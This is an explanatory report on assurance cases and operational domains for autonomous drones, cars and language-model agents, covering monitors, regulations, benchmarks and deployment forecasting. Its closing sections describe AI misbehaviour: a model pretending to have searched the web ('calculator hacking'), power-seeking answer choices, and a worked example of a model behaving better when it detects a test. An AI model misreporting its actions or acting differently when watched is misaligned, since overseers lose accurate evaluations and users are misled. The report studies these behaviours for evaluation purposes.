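The first two monitors found errors hardly better than chance. Enforcing the declared limits therefore removed few of the errors in this test, though the attribute monitor may still have detected departures from those limits correctly, since a network can work correctly outside them. Dario and colleagues take the gain from combining monitors as evidence that they complement one another. This evidence is weak, because three unrelated monitors with the same individual catch rates would together have caught about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% these caught. The paper concludes that monitors that reject so many good results aren't ready for safety-critical use.

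A second experiment altered the same images with blur, fog, noise and other effects. The detector of unfamiliar images did very differently depending on the effect:

| Effect | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, medium | 0% | 100% |
| Light fog | 63% | 41% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 85% | 22% |

The detector rejected every image with medium defocus blur, so researchers who had tested only that blur would have reported a perfect detection rate. On images with medium frosted blur, it missed more errors than random rejection would have, and would have seemed useless if tested on nothing else.

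The measured performance of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs someone chose for the test. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors can do well on known kinds of unfamiliar data and poorly on new ones. They want developers to specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". That makes the requirement testable, but both rates still depend on the mix of test inputs, and nobody knows how often each kind of unanticipated input will occur in operation. Developers can at least report results for each kind separately and reserve some kinds for testing only.

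False alarms also accumulate quickly when a camera takes many images. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. About 99% of its alarms are then false, and at ten images a second it raises roughly 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this delays its response when it really leaves its domain. Consecutive images are also similar, so a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the next more likely, and the requirement filters out fewer false alarms than it would if the images were independent.

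### From hazards to runtime confidence

A system can become gradually less reliable as conditions worsen, which a yes-or-no check against limits does not capture. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, a 2025 study of automated valet parking, tries to calculate a changing confidence score instead. The car drives itself from a drop-off area to a free space and must not hit a pedestrian.

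The researchers begin with what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and list the conditions each ability depends on. For the hazard that the car doesn't detect an object properly, they trace the possible causes and consequences. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combine to cause a larger one, links these events to measurable attributes such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. They then set limits for each attribute.

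The fault tree also provides the structure of a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on others. Experts set the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. The network combines the current conditions with the completeness of the training data, the test results and the object detector's own uncertainty. The software measures that uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs vary. If it starts to rain, the software updates the conditions in the network and recalculates the confidence.

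The only results are refined ODD boundaries and a demonstration in the CARLA driving simulator, where the software produced confidence scores as the car drove and a script changed the weather. An algorithm learned the boundaries from simulation runs, but two of the published rules conflict at 60 km/h in light rain. With all other conditions the same, one puts the car inside the ODD and the other puts it outside. If the fog values are visibility in metres, as the paper's table lists them, the rules for heavier rain are backwards, because they accept visibility below about 2,600 metres and reject better visibility.

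The study gives no rates for missed exits from the domain or false alarms, and it doesn't show that the car had fewer collisions. Linking hazards to attributes is still valuable because it gives a reason for monitoring each attribute. To rely on the score, an engineer would need to know whether it falls before the detector starts missing pedestrians, and how often it falls when nothing is wrong.

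### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and Ünal and colleagues note that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. The paper concludes that engineers shouldn't treat a faulty vehicle as simply working or not working. Such a vehicle might still be able to drive slowly to the next exit.

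Whether a car that has left its ODD should stop in its lane or drive on to a lay-by depends on how far away the lay-by is. Suppose that driving outside the ODD carries a 0.01% risk of a crash per second, and stopping in the lane carries a 1% risk of a crash before help arrives. If the car can reach a lay-by in 40 seconds, driving on carries a risk of about 0.4% and is the better choice. If the lay-by is three minutes away, the risk is about 1.8% and the car should stop in its lane. The two risks are equal when the lay-by is about 100 seconds away. A rule that always chose the same option would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

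Aircraft have fewer options. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. If its runway detector becomes unreliable during an approach, it can climb away, but it still has to land somewhere before its fuel runs out, without relying on that detector. The inspection drone can hover, but hovering in a wind above its limit drains the battery and keeps it in the conditions it needs to escape. Landing immediately could put it on a road or a power line.

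The fallback also has to work outside the ODD, where the system will often need it. A truck that stops because of heavy snow has to brake on snow, and the fog that blocks a car's cameras may also hide the hard shoulder. The fallback therefore needs its own declared domain, wider than the ODD, and tests within it. If the drone's engineers measured their emergency-landing failure rate of one in 500 in calm air, they have little evidence about landings in winds above 12 metres per second.

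## Writing the argument and meeting regulators' requirements

The maker of the inspection drone now has a written ODD, an agreed target distribution, a record of test flights and an emergency landing procedure for use outside the ODD. It still has to combine them into one argument that the utility and a regulator can check.

### A case for the inspection drone

Suppose the maker claims, with 95% confidence, that the drone will fail on fewer than one in 500 of the utility's coastal inspection flights over the next twelve months. This limit is looser than the earlier limit of one in 1,000 because it also covers flights on which the weather goes outside the ODD. Six other claims support this one. The test results are invented for this example, and the drone has a better wind monitor than before.

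| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The ODD is day and night, rain and icing, with wind up to 12 metres per second | A dated ODD document that gives a measurement for each attribute and lists the permitted combinations |
| 2. The ODD description includes every condition that could affect safety | A recorded decision on each item in a published inventory, and an investigation of every unexplained test failure |
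| 3. The test flights represent the target distribution: 70% clear day, 20% night, 9% rain, 1% icing | Weather records, the utility's flight plans, and a statistical comparison of the test flights with the mix |
| 4. Inside the ODD, the drone fails on at most one flight in 1,000 (97% confidence) | Four failures in 10,000 flights drawn at random from the target distribution |
| 5. At most 2.3% of flights leave the ODD (99% confidence) | 200 domain exits in 10,200 launches |
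| 6. After a domain exit, the drone fails to land safely at most 2.3% of the time (99% confidence) | It detected all 200 exits and landed safely each time |

The maker then adds the two sources of failure:

$$P \le 0.0010 + 0.023 \times 0.023 \approx 0.0015$$

The allowed chances of error in the three bounds are 3%, 1% and 1%, which add up to 5%, so the maker can claim the sum of the bounds with 95% confidence. That sum is 0.0005 below the limit of 0.002, which leaves a margin for conditions that the tests could not have included, such as a type of cable that the utility installs next spring. The top claim would still hold if such conditions made the drone fail on up to one flight in 2,000.

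Claims 1 and 2 are about the domain, while claims 3, 4 and 5 depend on the distribution. If icing rises from 1% to 5% of flights, the first two are still true, but claim 3 is false and the bound in claim 4 no longer applies.

The maker also has to explain how the evidence supports each claim. For claim 4, the flight log alone doesn't establish that the flights were independent, that the testers noticed every failure, or that the drone they tested is the one on sale, so the maker must argue for each of these.

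### York's patterns for the whole system

Safety engineers often start from a pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. SACE, the York guidance that supplied the operational domain model, contains several. Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and split it into one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. In the drone's case, claim 4 belongs to the first branch and claim 6 to the second.

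Inside the context, the developer shows that the system mitigates every hazardous scenario. A separate argument has to justify the context itself. It contains these claims:

- The domain model includes every element of the environment that could affect safe operation.
- It describes each element at an appropriate level of detail.
- The developer has completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios.

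The last claim is hard to support. Hawkins and colleagues also say that nobody can exhaustively specify the scenarios of an open environment such as a city street, so a developer can at best argue that the gaps are small.

None of these claims is about how often anything happens. The drone's maker could satisfy them all by listing icing and separating frost from freezing rain, without recording whether ice affects 1% of flights or 20%. Anyone who uses the pattern to support a failure rate therefore has to add something like claim 3.

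The branch for operation outside the context requires the system to recognise when it is leaving the context, follow a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe, and remain safe during the transition. A system often monitors a simplified boundary instead of the real one. In one of York's examples, a drone can fly in steady wind below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its software applies a single limit of 12 km/h. In another, a car cannot measure rainfall directly, so it treats the rainfall limit as reached when its wipers switch to rapid. The safety case has to justify each substitution. The wiper setting is acceptable because the wipers switch to rapid before the rain reaches the limit.

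Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system could make three kinds of error: reacting too early or too late, being mistaken about the boundary, or keeping its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Developers therefore have twelve combinations to check. The inspection drone's 200 safe landings are evidence about crossing the boundary, but they don't show that the drone waits long enough before taking off again.

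If the strategy is to hand control to a person, the case also needs evidence about how people take over. The guidance reports that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after automation hands over control. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time.

York also asks developers to document whose risk they are accepting. The engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the passengers and other road users who bear it. For the drone, the maker and the utility decide whether the risk is acceptable, but people who live under the power lines bear part of it.

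SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the drone's maker needs a separate plan for checking the share of next winter's flights that encounter icing.

### AMLAS and the learned components

For components that use machine learning, SACE refers developers to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), which York published in 2021. AMLAS guides developers through a component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment in the larger system, with an argument pattern for each stage.

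The data stage asks for four properties. For a neural network that finds cables in the drone's camera images, they might mean the following:

| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the intended operating domain? | The images come from a camera mounted at a different angle |
| Completeness | Do they cover the measurable dimensions of that domain? | No image shows a cable against snow |
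| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels correct? | Someone labelled a tree branch as a cable |
| Balance | How are the samples spread over classes and features? | Nearly all the images show clear days |

The developer has to justify any shortfall, and must keep the data for final verification away from the people who train the model.

Balancing a test set can conflict with matching the target distribution. Suppose the network misses cables in 1% of clear-day images, 2% of night images, 3% of images in rain and 10% in icing. A test set with equal numbers from each condition gives an error rate of 4%. Weighted by the drone's target distribution, the error rate is about 1.5%. The equal test set is better for comparing conditions, but its raw error rate is not the rate to expect on any real customer's flights.

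A developer can use both sets, or use the balanced one and reweight the results. Either way, the assurance case has to state which mix each error rate refers to. Relevance and completeness don't determine the mix, since a dataset can match the operating domain and cover all of it in the wrong proportions.

### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook its weak points. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes the search for weak points part of the writing. In this approach, a "defeater" is a specific reason to doubt a claim.

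Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used the approach in argument templates for autonomous systems, which they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. For example, three crashes in the drone's first 400 flights for the utility would be strong evidence against a limit of one failure in 500. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false. If pilots avoided ice while collecting the logs behind the target distribution, the 1% share for icing might still be correct, but the logs would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

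The following defeaters apply to the drone's case.

| Reason for doubt | Claim | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD omits electromagnetic interference | 2 | Measure it on test flights and compare failed flights with successful ones |
| Pilots in the old logs avoided ice | 3 | Recalculate the share from weather records and planned flights |
| The ice on test flights was mostly frost | 3 and 4 | Record the kind of ice and count freezing rain separately |
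| Many test flights took place on the same few days | 4 | Repeat the analysis with each day as one test |
| The testers overlooked some failures | 4 | Plant known faults and count how many they report |
| The maker has updated the software since the tests | 4 and 6 | Repeat the tests, or show that the update cannot affect flight |
| The wind sensor reads low in rain | 5 and 6 | Compare it with a calibrated instrument |
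| In all 200 exits, the wind rose gradually | 6 | Stage exits with sudden gusts |

Answering a defeater usually adds claims and evidence to the case. If an answer fails, the maker has to weaken the claim, for instance by removing freezing rain from the ODD.

Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. Suppose someone assigned to attack the drone's case finds that all four test failures happened in ice. About 100 of the 10,000 flights met ice, so the drone failed on roughly 4% of them. If icing rose to 5% of flights, the drone would fail on about $0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002$ of all flights, which uses up the entire limit even without counting domain exits. The maker's table is accurate but doesn't show how heavily the case depends on the share of icing.

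The search for defeaters has no natural end, since failing to think of another one doesn't show that none exists. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates, but the report's opening account of the method gives no measure of how many real problems such a search finds or misses.

### A number or a separate judgement

The drone's 95% figure allows for chance in the test results but not for the possibility that the target distribution is wrong. The maker could include that doubt in the figure or describe it separately.

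If the maker thinks there is a 4% chance that the distribution is wrong enough to invalidate the bound, the tests have to support the bound with 99% confidence to keep overall confidence at 95%. This simple method adds the two doubts together, so if the chance is 5% or more, no number of test flights from that distribution is enough. The maker would do better to spend its money on weather records, but that might be hard to see from a headline of "95% confidence" with a caveat in an appendix.

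Quantifying doubts also keeps small ones from being overlooked. A reviewer may reasonably dismiss a single doubt of 1%, but ten of them could add up to 10%. Including doubt in the calculation can even reverse a conclusion. In Salako and Zhao's example, a small doubt about whether tests were independent meant that a million clean tests supported less confidence than ten thousand did.

One objection to a single combined figure is that nobody knows where the 4% comes from. Changing it to 2% or 8% can affect the result more than thousands of flights, and an assessor under pressure to approve the drone could choose whichever value gives approval. The 4% also does not distinguish small errors in the distribution from large ones, although an icing share of 1.2% would matter far less than one of 10%. A reader can't tell from the combined figure whether the doubt is about the weather or a faulty failure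 detector, and so would not know what to monitor.

Bloomfield and colleagues first attach a confidence figure to the statistical result and list the other doubts separately as defeaters. They then combine the two using a "calculus of confidence", which they describe as very much a research topic. In many cases, they expect assessors to reduce each doubt until they judge it insignificant, and then leave the original confidence figure unchanged. This method produces a readable case, but many doubts that are insignificant individually could still be significant together.

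The better choice depends on whether data exist. Twenty winters of weather records can support a range for the share of icing flights, so the maker can calculate the bound for the worst share in that range. No comparable record exists for a condition missing from the ODD, so doubt about such a condition is better stated separately, with the evidence on each side, the name of whoever accepted the doubt, and an observation that would lead the utility to ground the drone.

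### What regulators and standards require

A developer also has to satisfy rules that differ in how much information they require about the domain and the distribution. The table compares seven of these rules, with dates to show which version of each it describes.

| Rule | Status or version | Domain | Distribution | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Not in force in December 2026 | ODD, but no common taxonomy | Implied by a comparison with human drivers | Monitoring and reporting |
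| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, consolidated March 2026 | Scenarios derived from the ODD | Implied by an indicative death rate | Reports of in-use data |
| US federal vehicle standards | Under review for automated vehicles | No ODD required | None | Separate crash-reporting order |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, third edition 2023 | ODD | Developer justifies its own tests | Safety performance indicators |
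| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | Authorised locations and circumstances | Implied by a comparison with human drivers | Government must monitor performance |
| EU aviation agency's AI guidance | Second issue, 2024 | ODD of the learned component | Data should be distributed like real inputs | Data for continuing safety assessment |
| US Defense Directive 3000.09 | 2023 edition | Limits on time, area and conditions | Realistic conditions, no stated mix | New tests after changes |

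#### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

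The United States and other countries that belong to a different vehicle agreement have a parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

Manufacturers must submit a safety case, and UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance metric. The drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules.

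This lets manufacturers write a case that suits their system, but it makes cases harder to compare. The drafters left a taxonomy for describing ODDs to later work, as GlobalAutoRegs records, so two manufacturers may mean different things by "heavy rain". The accompanying guidance is more precise about dependencies between ODD attributes and between their values, such as a lower speed limit in rain. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed wording on these dependencies, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises.

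Authorities can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Proposed guidance lets them choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These tests can expose a false claim about leaving the ODD, but a handful of chosen scenarios can't confirm a failure rate.

In an October 2026 paper, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper among the documents for a working group planning a second phase of the rules.

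Another paper in the same set, from the European Commission, tests precursors that could be monitored because crashes are too rare to give early warning. It used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead in a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving would correctly pick out the crash about 88.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. A manufacturer could use this measure to notice that a fleet has started following too closely, though most individual alarms would be false because crashes are so rare.

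#### European and American road rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already applies to fully automated vehicles and links their tests to the ODD. Manufacturers analyse the ODD and the behaviour it requires, then derive nominal, critical and failure scenarios. According to a recital (EUR-Lex), they must also report specified data from vehicles in use.

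Scenarios derived this way cover the domain without fixing how often each one occurs. But the 2022 text suggests, though it does not require, an acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Under the failure-free rule, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running continuously. The rate depends on the operating conditions during those hours, so a manufacturer could meet the criterion by counting mostly hours in safer conditions.

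The US federal standards mainly govern equipment and crash protection, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, such as vehicles with automated driving systems. Settling how the standards apply would remove regulatory obstacles for a car without a steering wheel, but would not establish where the car can drive safely.

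That subject falls under NHTSA's voluntary guidance, which the agency is now updating. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on topics including safety cases, validation and data monitoring. None is devoted to the ODD, though one on system capabilities could cover it. NHTSA has also asked to continue collecting crash reports for another three years, with lighter requirements.

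UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an ODD but sets no acceptable failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a standard that sets objectives and leaves the method to the developer. UL 4600's safety performance indicators are measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The utility's monthly share of icing flights would be a good indicator for the drone's claim 3.

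Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, an authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. The government must also publish safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025, ministers planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Both the UK standard and the UN's comparison with a competent human depend on the mix of conditions the car drives in. A car could be safer than a careful driver on dry motorways and more dangerous on wet city streets, so whether it passes depends on how much it drives on each. A manufacturer can avoid having to specify the mix only by showing that its car is at least as safe as the human driver in every class of conditions.

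#### Aircraft and weapons

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a distribution. In its 2024 guidance, it asks for the data for a learned component to be complete, meaning that they cover the component's ODD, and representative, meaning that their key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the intended use. The drone's cable detector could meet the first condition with equal numbers of images from each kind of weather. To meet the second, its maker would need to estimate how often each kind occurs. The 2024 guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

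Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended or, if they can't, to stop or request an operator's input. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon has to be tested again. The directive doesn't set a failure rate or a mix of conditions.

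## Language-model agents without a declared domain

A language-model agent is software in which a language model plans the steps of a task and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Suppose the utility gives its office staff one of these agents. On Monday they ask it to summarise inspection reports, and on Friday someone asks it to correct a customer's bill.

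As with the drone, the agent's overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives. But usually nobody has declared which classes of request the agent is meant to handle, and the staff can change the mix in an afternoon.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risk of general-purpose models is intractable to assess without an ODD, because the models have too many applications. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every use. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

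An ODD for such a model is hard to write as a list of attributes. Wind speed has a unit and can be measured with a sensor, but no instrument measures how ambiguous a request is. The danger may also depend on facts outside the request. For example, "Delete the old photos" is harmless if the folder contains copies but disastrous if it contains the originals.

Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy of five categories: the application, the people involved, the system's components and interfaces, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money. Assessors go through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. This can reveal hazards, but an entry such as "human health" is too broad for a program to decide whether a particular request is inside the domain. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to other work.

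### Limiting actions instead of conditions

Several proposals from 2026 limit what an agent may do, which is easier to specify than everything it may encounter. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" that consists of permitted actions, subject areas, rules the agent must never break, applicable regulations and a level of autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or refer a case to a person. It may not approve loans or trade, and must never tell a customer that it has reported them.

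*AI-GRACE* (2026) adds limits on accounts, counterparties, resources and duration. The following table applies limits of this kind to the utility's agent.

| Limit | Example | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | May draft a corrected bill but not issue it | Access controls |
| Data | May read inspection reports but not staff records | Access controls |
| Amount | May refund up to $50 per customer and $1,000 a day | A running total |
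| Duration | Must stop for review after 30 minutes | A timer |
| Subject | May explain a bill but not give legal advice | A judgement about what the text means |

Ordinary software can enforce the first four limits. The last needs a person or another model to enforce it, and either will sometimes be wrong. The daily total matters because many small refunds can add up to a large loss, and *AI-GRACE* requires approval to cover the combined effect of an agent's actions as well as each action separately.

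Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do but doesn't make it more accurate. An agent that can't issue bills may still draft wrong ones as often as before, and a clerk has to catch the errors.

An agent can also reach the edge of its permissions while working. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the agent act alone inside its envelope, ask at the boundary, and refer the matter to someone or do nothing outside it. Where the boundary is uncertain, the agent may act only if the probability that the action meets every requirement is high enough, and the threshold rises with the severity of the action. Sending a reminder might require a probability of 90%, and making a payment 99.9%. The scheme depends on accurate probabilities, so someone has to check that actions rated at 99.9% are acceptable that often.

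Permissions can change as evidence accumulates. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose assurance is downgraded loses the authority to execute transactions but may still analyse and recommend them. A more capable model doesn't automatically deserve more authority, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by what an organisation authorises them to do rather than what they can do.

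Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the proposal closest to a vehicle's ODD in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their example is a care robot directed by a language model. The robot's ODD covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, rules about who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. An "autonomy envelope" then sets the robot's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may continue before a check.

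One layer of software checks the robot's plan against its instructions and policies, a second checks that conditions are inside the ODD, and a third monitors its movements. If each layer works on 99.9% of tasks, all three work on at least 99.7%, even if their failures are related. But each percentage depends on the mix of tasks. Bensalem and colleagues also say that estimating such figures from records that aren't independent is an open problem.

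### How well test tasks represent use

Testing an agent against all its rules is already difficult. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test scenarios and checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements they covered. Their method generates scenarios from a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. It covered 48.3% of the requirements, while scenarios built around imaginary users covered 33.1%. Its advantage over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

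They also describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Sanctions screening was plainly part of the agent's job, but a test set could cover that category without including an accented name.

Public benchmarks also represent some kinds of work much better than others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment.

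| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more fields of work. One benchmark with 220 tasks touched 47.8% of the fields, while a programming benchmark with 2,294 tasks touched 13%. But the distribution of employment across fields isn't an operational profile for agents. If programmers use agents far more than lawyers do, a benchmark dominated by programming may be closer to actual use than one that matches the labour market.

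The time horizon, a widely used measure of what agents can do, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it from 228 tasks. METR chose the tasks to capture skills needed for research and software engineering, not as a random sample of anyone's work. Only 31 are estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of those, so the other 26 times are estimates.

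In an updated version of its task suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to its lack of rigid selection criteria. It concludes that defining the distribution of tasks is important.

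Repeated runs don't make up for a small number of tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each model typically attempts each task eight times, and the tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Even if a model completed all 31 long tasks and the tasks were independent, the failure-free rule would support an upper bound of only 9% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, and only for tasks selected in the same way.

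METR is cautious about applying such scores to real work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. It gives no horizon for 99% success, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The utility therefore can't use a time horizon to support a claim that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 bills.

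### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in such tests.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that passes one test may still fail occasionally. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, $p$, as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly. They then convert it to a score,

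$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that a share $1/n$ of queries should exceed:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the fitted line, and convert the score back to a probability.

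Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75. Two more increases give about 2% for the worst query in 100,000, which is far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

Even without such a query, an average elicitation probability of one in 100,000 gives a more than 99% chance of at least one failure in 500,000 queries.

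Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated queries that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job and forecast how often it would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The new method was again more accurate overall.

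These results are encouraging for extrapolating to more queries of the same kind. However, the test and "deployment" queries came from the same generator, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. If users start making a new kind of request that often triggers the behaviour, the line fitted to the old requests won't predict the increase. The forecasts also lack confidence bounds, so they can't replace the failure-free rule in an assurance case. They are more useful for deciding where to test further.

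### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to past conversations can test on real requests instead of generated ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those in actual use.

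When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the replay. The replay had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

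The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of using older conversations from the effect of differences between the test software and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The test therefore needed to match the model's surroundings as well as the mix of requests.

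The mix of conversations still matters, because rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the predictions are least certain for those groups. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

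Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions change files and other systems. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated records and chose wrongly which was real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those resources, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. Both the simulator and the judge were GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws.

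Outside assessors rarely have private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and that use has changed since those conversations took place.

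### When a model recognises a test

A language model may detect signs that a request is part of a test and answer differently, whereas a drone's performance in freezing rain does not depend on whether engineers are watching. The model's failure probability within a class of requests can therefore differ between testing and use, even if the requests match in every respect the assessor has listed.

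Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000 when it classifies the request as a test, and on one in 100 otherwise. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 0.02% and the rate in use is about 0.95%, or 48 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

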